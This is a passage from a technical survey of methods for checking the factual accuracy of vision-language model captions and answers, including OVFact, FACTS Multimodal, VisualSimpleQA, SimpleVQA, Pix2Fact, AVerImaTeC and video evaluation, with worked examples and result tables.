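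If *C* is the set of objects in the caption and *G* is the subset that the tools find, precision is |*G*|/|*C*|. To measure coverage, the method also needs a set *R* of objects that the caption should have mentioned. It can take these from a human caption, or have the tools search the image for 2,792 kinds of object and use the ones they find. It then converts all the names into numerical representations and computes

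$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\ \max_{c \in C}\ \cos(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{c})$$

Each object in *R* is compared with the closest name in the caption. "Bird" gets substantial credit for a pigeon, but even an unrelated word can get some. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, as in SAFE.

Wysoczańska and colleagues tested the tools on objects named in human-written captions. The tools found 72% of these objects in one set of images and 79% in another, so an accurate caption would get a precision of only about 0.72 or 0.79. The images with the 72% result have more detailed captions, so the method may penalise detail even when it is correct. The test does not measure how often the tools report objects that are absent.

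In a second validation, people compared captions from pairs of models and chose the more accurate and the more complete one. OVFact's precision score matched their choice on accuracy in 72.1% of cases, and its coverage score matched their choice on completeness in 80.7%. ALOHa, an earlier metric, matched their choice on accuracy in 48.6%, even though it used human reference captions. OVFact's match rate on accuracy ranged from 50% for GPT-4V against InstructBLIP to 91% for InstructBLIP against PaLI-5B. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 9 to 17 comparisons per pair, or about 72 in total. If the samples were that small, chance could move the 72.1% by about ten points either way.

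OVFact also checks less than FaithScore. It looks for objects together with their visible attributes, so it may catch a wrong coat colour, but it doesn't check relations such as who is feeding whom. Its instructions for listing objects require the singular form, which turns "two pigeons" into "pigeon", so it would not detect the wrong count in the example of the invented photograph.

### Judging claims separately or together

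Both methods check each claim or object on its own, so they can miss an error. Suppose the photograph shows two women: one in a red coat reading a newspaper, and one in a blue coat feeding pigeons. "A woman is wearing a red coat" and "A woman is feeding pigeons" are both true, but the caption is false because it describes them as the same woman.

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) tested how much the context matters, using SNLI-VE, a collection of English statements about photographs. Each statement is labelled by whether the image supports it, contradicts it, or leaves it undecided ("neutral"). A language model split each statement into claims. Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, then judged the whole statement, its claims one by one, or its claims together as parts of one statement.

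When the judge assessed each claim separately, a rule combined the verdicts. The statement counted as supported if the image supported every claim, contradicted if the image contradicted any claim, and neutral otherwise. Compared with judging the whole statement, this corrected 468 of the 17,901 test cases but introduced 644 errors, a net loss of about one percentage point. When the judge saw the claims together, its best accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 75.4% for whole statements. Accuracy rose to 76.5% when the judge also split the statement into claims.

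Vethiappan and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only if the judge keeps the context. This result may not apply directly to a score like FaithScore, which averages over claims. Under their rule, a single wrong verdict can change the label of the whole statement. If a judge is right on 90% of claims and its errors are independent, all four verdicts on a four-claim statement are right only 66% of the time. In an average, one wrong verdict out of four shifts the score by a quarter. Some of the loss from splitting may therefore come from the rule rather than from worse verdicts on single claims. Nearly two thirds of the statements also contained only one claim, so there was nothing in them to split.

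In the example with two women, an extractor can write "The woman in the red coat is feeding the pigeons", so the judge can tell which woman is meant without reading the other claims. An evaluator can also show the judge the full caption, but should test this first, because the open text judges in Niwa and colleagues' study did worse when they saw the full answer.

The neutral label, for statements that the image neither confirms nor rules out, was the hardest for every method in the study. Vethiappan and colleagues took a majority vote over twelve predictions, and it correctly identified only 55% of the neutral statements. A judge with this weakness may mark "The station is Rossio" as supported because the building looks plausible, or as contradicted because no sign is visible.

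### Errors that the judge shares with the tested model

The main objection to a vision-language judge is that it may make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. Models learn which things usually appear together. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a caption that added a fork to a plate of broccoli. A language model without access to the picture also predicted "fork" as the next word. A judge that has learned the same association may also report a fork that isn't there.

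Li and colleagues found such a pattern in four models from 2023. On average, 42% to 55% of the objects that a model wrongly named in an image were among the ten most common of the 80 types in MSCOCO. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten types that most often appear with one. Much of the models' training data came from MSCOCO, which may explain the similarity.

Errors that the judge shares with one model make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose the image supports 90% of each of two models' claims, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the supported claims. If the judge accepts 10% of the first model's false claims, that model scores 0.865. If the judge shares the second model's expectations and accepts half of its false claims, the second model scores 0.905. The correction for judge errors described earlier would not remove this lead if the evaluator used the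 same error rates for both models.

In Jing and colleagues' study, LLaVA-1.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it came first among the six open models. GPT-4V and Gemini later scored higher with the same method, so being the judge did not guarantee first place. But the human check covered only LLaVA and InstructBLIP, so it is unclear how much of LLaVA-1.5's lead over the other open models was real.

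A judge may also pay too little attention to the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that such judges tend to favour more informative answers, whether or not the image supports them. It proposes having the judge first write a corrected version of the answers, then compare the original answers with it. This reduced the bias, but the judge sometimes left false details in the corrected version.

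#### Would other evidence help?

**Object detectors** do not predict the next likely word, so they are less likely to report a fork just because there is a plate. But OVFact's tools missed more than a fifth of the objects that people had described, and they cannot check most relations between objects. Wysoczańska and colleagues report particular difficulty with distant, partly hidden and very detailed objects. Detectors are most useful as a second check on whether an object is present, especially when they find nothing but the vision-language judge accepts the claim.

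**Human reference captions** let a text-only judge grade a description. *VisionThink* (2025) reports that text-only judges, which compared an answer with a known correct one, were more accurate than vision-language judges. A check of 1,000 cases found no errors. But a long description is much harder to grade than an answer to a question with a known answer, because no reference caption mentions everything in a picture.

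*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the use of human references. The study measured the precision of captions by 14 models in two ways. The first was the share of objects named in a caption that also appeared in the references. For the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 split the caption into claims and labeled them, and one group of claims was left out of the count. Qwen3.5-4B came last by the first method, with 0.313, and first by the second, with 0.879. Its captions were about 5,200 characters long and included many details that the references lacked, along with long passages of reasoning that made no claim about the image. The first method counts details missing from the references as errors, even when they are visible in the image.

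In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), GPT-4o judges each claim against both the image and a detailed human description. It can use the description to correct its reading of the image, and the image to confirm details that the description omits. For those details, the evaluation still depends on how accurately GPT-4o reads the image.

**Several judges** help only to the extent that their errors differ. According to *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026), Kohli found that nine text-only judges carried about as much independent information as two. A standard formula for averages of correlated measurements shows how this can happen. If *n* judges are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*, they are worth

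$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With *n* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.44, the result is 2, and no number of further judges of the same kind could raise it above 2.3.

In Vethiappan and colleagues' study, a majority vote over twelve predictions from two models was right on 76.9% of the statements, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best single prediction. A small classifier that learned from labelled examples when each prediction was reliable reached 80.3%. It improved mostly on neutral statements and did somewhat worse on contradicted ones. It would probably need retraining for a different pair of models.

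*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) uses five judges from four model families and trains them on different samples to make them less alike. This is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies may still have learned from similar pictures and captions.

**Human audits** are the only one of these replies that directly measures the errors a judge shares with a tested model. An annotator in Jing and colleagues' study needed about three and a half minutes per answer, so an evaluator can audit a sample instead of every answer. As with text judges, the sample needs enough false claims, but here it needs them from each tested model, because the judge may share one model's errors and not another's. The evaluator can write additional false claims using POPE's method, which chooses absent objects that usually accompany the visible ones.

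Judges can make an audit faster by marking their evidence in the image. *VisExMEM* (2026) instructs the judge to draw a box around the evidence for each claim before scoring it. If a caption mentions three dogs and the judge marks only two, an auditor can see at once which dogs it counted. When a claim concerns something absent from the image, there may be nothing to mark. A box also doesn't prove that the judge based its verdict on that region.

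### Precision rewards vague captions

"A woman is outdoors" would have a precision of 1.0 for the invented photograph because it contains almost no detail, while the pigeon caption gets at most 0.83. Jing and colleagues' results show the same incentive in real answers. InstructBLIP's FaithScore was 0.895 for answers that mentioned one object and 0.662 for those that mentioned ten. Jing and colleagues suggest reporting the average answer length with the score, but length is a poor measure of coverage, since a model can fill a long answer with repetition.

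The right balance between coverage and reliability depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of people with visual impairments, some of whom preferred captions that covered more and others captions that were more reliable. A single score that combines coverage and reliability doesn't show how well a model does on each.

Measuring coverage requires a list of what a good description should contain. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, had people write long descriptions of 300 images, split these into single facts and checked the resulting lists by hand. A text-only judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares a model's caption with each fact on the list and decides whether the caption describes it correctly, describes it wrongly or does not mention it. If *N* counts the facts in each group,

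$$C = \frac{N_{\text{right}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{right}} + N_{\text{wrong}} + N_{\text{missing}}} \qquad P = \frac{N_{\text{right}}}{N_{\text{right}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Suppose the list for the pigeon photograph has ten facts: the woman, her coat, its colour, the pigeons, their number, the feeding, and four things the caption omits, such as a tram in the background. The caption mentions six of the facts, five of them correctly, so *C* is 60% and *P* is 83%. The caption "A woman is outdoors" would have a *P* of 100% but a *C* of 10%.

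*C* counts wrong descriptions as covered, so a model can raise it by guessing. Multiplying *C* by *P* gives the share of all listed facts that the caption describes correctly, which is closer to the usual meaning of coverage. The last column below gives this product for six of the models tested. The product is approximate if the published scores are averages over images.

| | Facts mentioned, *C* (%) | Mentioned facts described correctly, *P* (%) | All facts described correctly (%) |
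|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 59.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0 | 85.4 | 52.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5 | 72.6 | 33.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 48.3 | 65.2 | 31.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.2 | 50.4 | 20.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 43.5 | 45.1 | 19.6 |

Measured by *C*, the smallest InternVL model covers more than the 8B version, and the smaller LLaVA model covers more than the larger one. Both rankings reverse when only correct descriptions are counted.

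*P* also differs from factual precision in FaithScore because the judge goes through the list of facts rather than the caption. If the pigeon caption had mentioned an umbrella that isn't in the image, and no fact on the list concerned umbrellas, the error would not lower *P*. An evaluator who uses such a list still needs to extract and check the caption's own claims.

*A Glance Is All You Need* measures coverage with questions instead. People verify a set of questions about each image, and a model then answers them from the caption alone. Coverage is the share it answers correctly. The model must not see the image, since it might then answer questions about things the caption omits. Even without the image, it can sometimes guess. If a caption mentions pigeons, for example, "outdoors" is a safe answer to a question about the setting. Asking the same questions with an empty caption would show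 how many correct answers come from guessing.

Liu and colleagues also offer a practical reason to report both figures. They trained models on captions from ten captioning systems. *C* predicted performance better than *P* for models that answer questions about images, but *P* predicted it better for models that generate images. This evidence is suggestive, because there were only ten systems and *C* included wrong descriptions.

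## Checking answers that need both the image and outside knowledge

A picture often contains only part of the answer to a question about it. Suppose someone photographs an old locomotive and asks when it was introduced. The model has to read the number on the front, identify the locomotive from it, and recall the date. If it gives only a wrong year, the evaluator cannot tell whether it misread the number, misidentified the locomotive, or recalled the wrong date. A correct year doesn't prove that every step worked either, because the model may have mistaken the locomotive for another one introduced in the same year.

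A longer answer can show where a model went wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes a response to this question about a Mexican locomotive numbered 2203. The model named the railway and the number correctly, then dated the type to 1939 and the individual machine to 1945. The reference answer is 1949. The model had clearly read the image and identified the locomotive, so the error is in the date. But the wording of the question may be part of the problem, since "what year was it introduced" could refer to the type, the machine or its first year on that railway.

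### Two sources for one answer

An evaluator who splits such an answer into claims has to choose a source for checking each one. They can check claims about what is visible against the image, and the rest against an encyclopedia or website, such as the claim that Rossio station, from the pigeon caption, is in Lisbon. A claim that identifies something in the image needs both, since the judge has to compare the image with a description or reference photograph of the thing named.

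A wrong identification also affects the claims that follow. Another response in *The FACTS Leaderboard* concerns a photograph of a brown butterfly of the genus *Racta*. Asked for the genus, the model answered *Thymelicus*:

| Claim in the response | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It has hooked antennae | Image | Supported |
| It belongs to the family Hesperiidae | Image and reference work | Supported |
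| It belongs to the genus *Thymelicus* | Image and reference work | Contradicted |
| The species is common in Europe | Reference work | Depends on the species meant |

The last claim is true of the two species that the model suggested, but the butterfly in the picture lives in South and Central America. If the extractor writes "The Small Skipper is common in Europe", the model gets credit for a fact about the wrong animal, and the answer scores 3/4. If the extractor writes "The butterfly in the picture is common in Europe", the claim fails and the answer scores 2/4. The second version is better for a reader who wants to know about the butterfly in the picture.

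### FACTS Multimodal

Google's researchers avoid having to choose a source by having people prepare the facts in advance. Their FACTS Multimodal test, part of a suite released in December 2025, has 711 public questions and 811 private ones. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, holds the private questions and runs the evaluation. About 46% of the public questions ask for a description or caption, and 20% ask the model to recognise an object or other entity. The rest involve culture, charts, reasoning, counting and similar tasks. Many of the questions therefore need little outside knowledge.

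For each question, annotators wrote a rubric listing the relevant facts. A satisfactory answer has to include the essential facts, while non-essential facts give context. For the locomotive, the essential facts are its identity and the year 1949. Its orange colour and its location in a railway museum are non-essential.

A judge model then applies two tests to each response:

- **Coverage:** the response includes the essential facts.
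- **No contradiction:** nothing in the response conflicts with the rubric, common knowledge or the image.

A response counts as accurate only if it passes both tests. The locomotive response failed both because it included one of two essential facts and contradicted the other. A response about a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet included all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's name as white text in a corner of the mural, when the name is in black text below the mural. A single wrong detail thus makes a long description count as inaccurate, whereas a description with 19 correct claims and one false one would have a factual precision of 0.95.

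The published totals for the two tests also show how often responses failed only one of them. The first column below is the published accuracy, and the other three follow from the totals (all in %):

| | Accurate | Covers the facts but contradicts something | No contradiction but incomplete | Fails both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9 | 20.8 | 11.9 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 22.3 | 11.2 | 20.4 |
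| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2 | 22.9 | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 25.7 | 32.1 | 6.3 | 35.9 |

The top three are too close to rank, since each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, but they fail in different ways. When a Gemini response failed only one test, it usually included the essential facts but added something false, while GPT-5 more often left out essential facts.

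Gemini 3 Pro came first over the whole suite with 68.8%, the average of its 46.1% on the image test and its scores on three text tests: 83.8% with web search, 76.4% from memory and 69.0% on faithfulness to documents. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the launch announcement, notes that scores were generally lowest on the image test. The low scores do not show that images are harder, because a long description has more opportunities to go wrong than a short factual answer. It is more informative that Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points with web search and 13 from memory, but not at all on images. In March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro still led the image test, ahead of 20 other models, with the same score of 46.9%. That ranking predates the current leading models.

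#### How reliable is the judge?

To validate the coverage test, people and the judge both marked which essential facts each response supported. The rank correlation between their percentages was 0.64. The researchers then turned the percentages into pass or fail verdicts with a threshold of 0.5, which gave a macro-F1 of 72.3. They don't make clear whether the leaderboard also uses this threshold. If it does, a response can pass without much of the detail listed as essential in the rubric.

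The judge's error rates in the validation also fit the leaderboard poorly. The judge passed only 64% of the responses that people had passed. At that rate, even a model whose responses were all complete would get a coverage of about 64%, yet Gemini 3 Pro got 68.4%. The judge may be more lenient towards newer models' responses, or the leaderboard may apply a different rule.

The judge did better on contradictions, with a macro-F1 of 78.2. It still missed 22% of the cases where people had found a contradiction and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. Errors of this size matter little for the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, but they make differences of a few points hard to interpret.

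### Asking again without the image

FACTS Multimodal gives one verdict for both recognizing what is in the image and recalling facts about it. To find out which step fails, *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asks each question twice, once with the image and once in text that names the object. One question shows a toy-like blue train and asks when the animated series featuring "this train" first came out. The text version asks about "the little train Thomas" instead. The answer to both is 1984.

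If a model answers the text version correctly and the image version wrongly, it knows the fact but probably failed to recognise the train. If it gets both wrong, it doesn't know the fact, and we can't tell from its answers whether it recognised the train.

Suppose a model answers 100 such pairs as follows:

| | Text version right | Text version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image version right | 55 | 5 |
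| Image version wrong | 25 | 15 |

It answers 80 questions correctly in text and 60 with the image. From the image version alone, its 40 errors look alike. The text version shows that in 25 of them the model had the knowledge and that in the other 15 it did not. Wang and colleagues summarise the loss as relative degradation:

$$RD = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{text}} - \text{score}_{\text{image}}}{\text{score}_{\text{text}}}$$

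Here the relative drop is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%. But the model failed on 25 of the 80 questions whose answers it knew, which is 31%. The first figure is lower because the model answered five other questions correctly only with the image, perhaps by chance or because the picture offered an extra clue. Reporting all four cells of the table shows the full loss.

Under two strong assumptions, *RD* is the share of images in which the model fails to identify the right thing. Let *v* be the share of images in which it identifies the right thing, and *k* the share of facts that it knows. If the two are independent and a wrong identification never leads to a right answer, the image score is *v* × *k* and the text score is *k*, so *RD* = 1 − *v*. In practice, a model is more likely both to recognise a famous building and to know about it, so *RD* probably understates how often the model misidentifies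 things across the whole test.

VisualSimpleQA has 500 questions with short, fixed answers. The images for 300 of them come from public datasets, which models may have seen in training, and annotators collected the other 200 from the web. A harder subset of 129 questions favours small details, low resolution, specific identities and obscure facts. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Text | Image | *RD* | Hard subset, text | Hard subset, image | Hard subset, *RD* |
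|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 67.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4 | 61.4 | 20.7 | 54.3 | 37.2 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8 | 64.0 | 12.1 | 47.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4 | 51.2 | 19.2 | 38.8 | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0 | 40.8 | 18.4 | 24.0 | 20.2 | 15.8 |

These models are old, but the comparison still shows what the method adds. GPT-4o and Claude did equally well in text, so Claude's lower score with images comes from the image side of the task. GPT-4o failed on 32.4% of the questions with images and 22.4% in text, so up to 22.4 points of its failures with images could come from missing knowledge, which better vision alone would not fix.

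Abstentions can distort the comparison. Llama declined 26% of the text questions but only 14% of the image questions, which lowered its text score and made its *RD* look small. Among the questions it attempted, its accuracy fell from 67.6% with text to 47.3% with images, a relative drop of 30% instead of the 18% measured across all questions. QVQ-72B declined so many text questions that it scored higher with images than without, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the *RD* comparison.

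DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, and people agreed with it on 94 of the 100 they checked. Naming the object in the text is a larger limitation, because it removes the need both to see the object and to identify it. The comparison can show that a model failed to identify the object from the image, but not whether it overlooked the billboard or saw it and did not recognise the brand.

### SimpleVQA in English and Chinese

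*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests identification directly. It has 1,013 questions in English and 1,012 in Chinese, each with one short answer that should not change over time. The researchers took images and questions from five existing datasets and from web searches, and used GPT-4o to rewrite many of them. They then removed the questions that four models had all answered correctly. Two annotators checked the remaining answers against sources such as Wikipedia and Baidu's encyclopedia. The final set kept 2,025 of the 8,360 candidate questions.

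As a control, eight models tried to answer without seeing the image. They got between 2% and 10% right, so the questions do depend on the picture. With the image, the percentages of correct answers for some of the 18 models were:

| | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.8 | 50.7 |
| ERNIE-VL | 54.0 | 40.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 51.7 | 39.2 |
| Doubao-vision-pro-128k | 51.1 | 28.5 |
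| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.0 | 50.7 |

The Chinese and English questions are different, so comparing models with each other is more informative than comparing one model's scores across the two languages. Doubao scored 3 points higher than Claude on the Chinese questions and 21 points lower on the English ones, and a general difference in difficulty between the two sets cannot explain that change.

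The subjects of the questions probably explain much of it. On Chinese history and culture, Doubao's F-score (which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones) was 44.9, compared with 34.4 for Claude. On European and American history and culture, Doubao scored 23.7 and Claude scored 42.7. However, Qwen2.5-VL, also from a Chinese company, did slightly better on the English questions.

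To separate seeing from knowing, Cheng and colleagues wrote a simpler "atomic question" for each item. If the original asks when the person in the picture was born, the atomic question asks who the person is. On 569 questions where the two differed, they tested three vision-language models on the original question, on the atomic question, and on the original question with the atomic answer supplied as a hint (all in % correct):

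| | Original question | Atomic question | Original question with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7 | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.4 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The hint raised all three models' scores by 5 to 15 points, so recognition was part of the problem. But the models still failed on 30% to 38% of the questions when they were told what the picture showed. Cheng and colleagues attribute those failures to missing knowledge, although some may be errors of reasoning.

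They also treat a wrong answer to the atomic question as a sign that the model did not understand the image. GPT-4o's results suggest that this rule attributes too many failures to vision. If GPT-4o could answer correctly only after a correct identification, it must have answered nearly all of the questions about things it identified, yet it got only 62% of all questions right when given the identification. It probably answered some of the original questions correctly after failing the atomic ones. For instance, it may have recognised a film without being able to name the actor that the atomic question asked about.

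### Cropping the image and searching the web

Text versions and hints replace the image with words, whereas *Pix2Fact* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the image but made the relevant part easier to find. Its 1,000 high-resolution photographs show streets, shops, markets and similar scenes, and average 21 million pixels. Annotators with doctorates wrote one question for each photograph, taking 35 to 40 minutes per question. Each question depends on a small detail in the photograph and on a fact that the model should have to look up. For example, one asks how many stores a clothing brand visible in the picture had worldwide in the 2024 financial year.

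Models answered under four conditions. They saw either the full photograph or a close crop of the relevant object made by an expert, and they worked either with or without web search. The percentages of correct answers for five of the ten models were:

| | Full image | Crop | Full image with search | Crop with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6 | 18.6 | 29.1 | 39.0 |
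| Grok 4.20 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.7 | 4.9 | 16.8 | 26.2 |

The best result, 51.7%, is for the easiest condition. The crop that Jiang and colleagues call "visual ground truth" only shows the model where to look. The model still has to recognise the brand or read the sign, whereas the text questions in VisualSimpleQA supply the name.

Across the nine models tested in all four conditions, cropping added an average of 3.2 points without search and 10.8 points with it. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a synergy between the two. Most of it is expected when a question takes two steps, because finding the right shop sign helps only if the model can then obtain the fact. If accuracy is the product of the success rates at the two steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in the other three conditions predict 42.4 × 21.0/18.4 = 48.4% for cropping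 with search, close to the actual 51.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 32.9%, against a predicted 30.5%. Qwen3.6-27B is an exception, scoring 26.2% against a predicted 17.5%.

Jiang and colleagues give three causes for the remaining failures:

1. Models misread or misidentify the detail even in the crop.
2. They search superficially, trying a few keywords without refining them.
3. They fail to find obscure local information, such as a small shop's opening hours or a telephone number, which may be several clicks deep in a website.

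The error analysis supports the second and third causes better than the first. Among the search failures, 43.5% came from badly formed queries and 39.1% from not finding the right page. In the other 17.4%, the model found the information but failed to use it. However, these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 23 failures. Cropping the image corrected all 18 visual errors identified in the analysis. In one case, the model first reported a New Balance logo on a woman's shoes, then correctly identified them as Nikes in the cropped image.

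Other details of the analysis do not match the main results. It gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 92.5% with the crop and search, compared with 51.7% in the main results. It also describes searches by Claude Opus 4.7, which the main test ran without search. The 121 cases analysed are evidently not a representative sample, so they illustrate the causes but not how common each one is.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, so its verdicts could have been biased towards its own answers. In audits, people agreed with 94% of its verdicts on its own answers and 97% on Claude's. Even if all the errors had been in its favour, they could not account for its 19-point lead over GPT-5.4. Scores with search are harder to compare because the commercial models used their own companies' search tools, so a better score may reflect a better search engine.

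### When the image is not a trustworthy source

All these tests assume that the image is genuine and shows what the question implies. But an old photograph of a flood may circulate with a caption saying it was taken last week in another city, or an image may be AI-generated. Drchal (2026) explains in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* that the truth of a claim that comes with an image depends on the text, what the image contains, whether someone has edited it, and whether it appears in the right context.

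Suppose a user uploads a generated picture of a flooded square and asks what happened there. A judge that relies on the image would accept the answer that the square flooded. Under the rules of FACTS Multimodal, it might even penalise a response that denies the flood, since the denial seems to contradict the image. The evaluator therefore has to check the image before using it as evidence about the world:

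- **Origin.** A reverse image search finds web pages that contain the same picture or similar ones. These may lead to the photographer, or to an original that reveals an edit.
- **Date.** If a copy appeared online before the event in the caption, the picture cannot show that event. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because the search may have missed it.
- **Place.** Signs, buildings and landscape can be compared with maps and other photographs of the supposed location.

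AVerImaTeC, a set of 1,297 claims with images from real fact-checking articles, includes evidence of this kind. For each claim, annotators recorded questions, answers and web evidence. All the evidence dates from before the claim, so a system cannot simply find the published fact-check. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested systems on 352 of the claims. The fact-checkers had used reverse image search for 67% of these 352 claims, written sources for 85% and image analysis for 21%.

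Systems had to collect evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. A verdict counted only if the system also scored at least 0.3 out of 1 for finding the annotators' evidence. Without this condition, a system that always answered "refuted" would have scored 0.78.

The best of six teams, HUMANE, scored 0.5455, compared with 0.1136 for the organisers' baseline. The second team was only three claims behind. Drchal's cheaper system, which used one reverse image search per picture and one request to a vision-language model per claim, came third with 0.3466. The organisers recommend using several reverse image search engines, since a single one may find no relevant page. HUMANE also reloaded the supplied web pages with browser software, because the original copies were sometimes empty or contained only menus and cookie notices.

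HUMANE got none of the roughly 21 claims labelled "not enough evidence" right. This is a small sample, but no other team got more than 14% of them right. An evaluator who relies on such a system may get a firm verdict on a picture whose origin nobody has established.

The scores also depend on a model that compares each system's evidence with the annotators'. On 100 claims, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had covered, while two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was lowest, at 0.06, for evidence from the winning team, HUMANE, so the automatic scores are least reliable for that team. HUMANE had submitted only text, and the reference evidence sometimes included the image. Human raters often considered the text sufficient, but the automatic comparison could mark it down for the missing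 image.

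## Checking claims about video

A claim about a video can be true at one moment and false at the next. A vision-language judge like FaithScore's can check a claim against a single frame, but as with photographs, it may make the same errors as the tested model. With video, the evaluator also has to decide which frames to give the judge and whether to include the sound.

Suppose a one-minute clip shows the woman in the red coat again. She throws bread to pigeons from second 10 to second 30. At second 40 a tram rings its bell, and the pigeons fly off. The caption "Lisbon, 2019" appears for the last three seconds. Claims about the clip need different kinds of evidence:

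| Claim | What it concerns | Evidence the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| The woman feeds pigeons | An action | Frames from between second 10 and second 30 |
| She feeds them before the bell rings | Order | Both events, including the sound |
| She feeds them for about 20 seconds | Duration | The start and the end of the feeding |
| She throws bread three times | Repetition | Closely spaced frames throughout the feeding |
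| The bell frightens the pigeons away | Cause | The sound and the flight, which still show only that one followed the other |
| Nobody else enters the square | Absence | The whole clip |
| The clip shows Lisbon | On-screen text | The last three seconds, plus an outside source to confirm the caption |

A claim about a video therefore needs an interval in which it should be true. If the judge accepts any claim that is true at some moment, a description in which the pigeons fly off before the woman feeds them can get full marks, because both events happen. The extractor can prevent this by keeping the order in the claim ("The pigeons fly off after the woman has fed them") or by adding times.

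Speech and on-screen text show only what somebody said or wrote. If a narrator says a bridge opened in 1932, only an outside source can confirm the date, and a judge without access to the audio cannot check that the narrator said it.

### Which frames the model and the judge see

Many models receive only a sample of a video's frames. Sixty-four evenly spaced frames from an hour of video lie about 56 seconds apart. If an event lasts *d* seconds and starts at a random point in a video of *T* seconds, the chance that at least one of *n* frames shows it is approximately

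$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d \cdot n}{T}\right)$$

The chance that the model gets a frame from a five-second event in that hour is about 9%, or 2% with 16 frames. The model would need 720 frames to guarantee one from every five-second event, and 1,440 to guarantee two. Telling whether somebody is opening or closing a door requires at least two frames.

The judge has the same problem, and its frames may not match the model's. Suppose both receive 64 frames, but the model's come from the start of each 56-second stretch and the judge's from the middle. The two sets are 28 seconds apart, so a five-second event that appears in the model's frames will not appear in the judge's. If a description contains 20 claims, 16 of them true, and the judge counts four of the true ones as unsupported because they concern such events, the measured factual precision falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

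Giving the judge the model's own frames solves this, but if the visitor who enters for five seconds isn't in those frames, the judge accepts the false claim that nobody came in. An evaluation can check claims against the model's frames to measure whether the model described its input correctly, and then against the whole video to measure whether a viewer can rely on the description. Comparing the two results shows how many errors come from frames the model never received.

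Even careful studies do not always give every model the same input. Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, compared six recent models on the same clips but left frame sampling and resolution to each provider. The amount of input per second of video differed by a factor of 12 between models. An evaluation protocol should therefore fix, or at least report:

- **Frames:** how many the model receives, how far apart they are, and at what resolution.
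- **Sound:** whether the model and the judge hear it. Khedia and colleagues removed it.
- **Transcript:** whether either receives one, and who or what produced it.
- **The judge's access:** the model's frames, extra frames around the time of each claim, the whole video, or only a written description of it.

### INFACT: the same questions about altered videos

Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, tested faithfulness and factuality separately, using 9,800 questions about real and generated videos. The faithfulness questions have three levels:

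1. Static content, such as objects, colours, counts and visible text.
2. Actions and motion, including how often somebody repeats an action.
3. Relations in space and time, such as the order of events or the moment when something changes.

The factuality questions cover three kinds of knowledge. Domain knowledge includes recognising a city or a festival. Procedural knowledge is knowing whether the steps of a task, such as a repair, are in a workable order. For these questions, the researchers created wrong versions of instructional videos by shuffling the steps. Physical knowledge is knowing whether the events in a video could happen, and these questions use generated videos that break physical laws. The last two kinds fit the term "factuality" only loosely, since their questions test whether a video is plausible rather than whether a statement about the world is true.

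Each model answered under up to four conditions, which Yang and colleagues call modes:

- **Base:** the original video.
- **Visual degradation:** noise, motion blur or heavy compression.
- **Evidence corruption:** inserted captions that are irrelevant or false, garbled subtitles that are out of step with the picture, or small pixel changes designed to mislead models.
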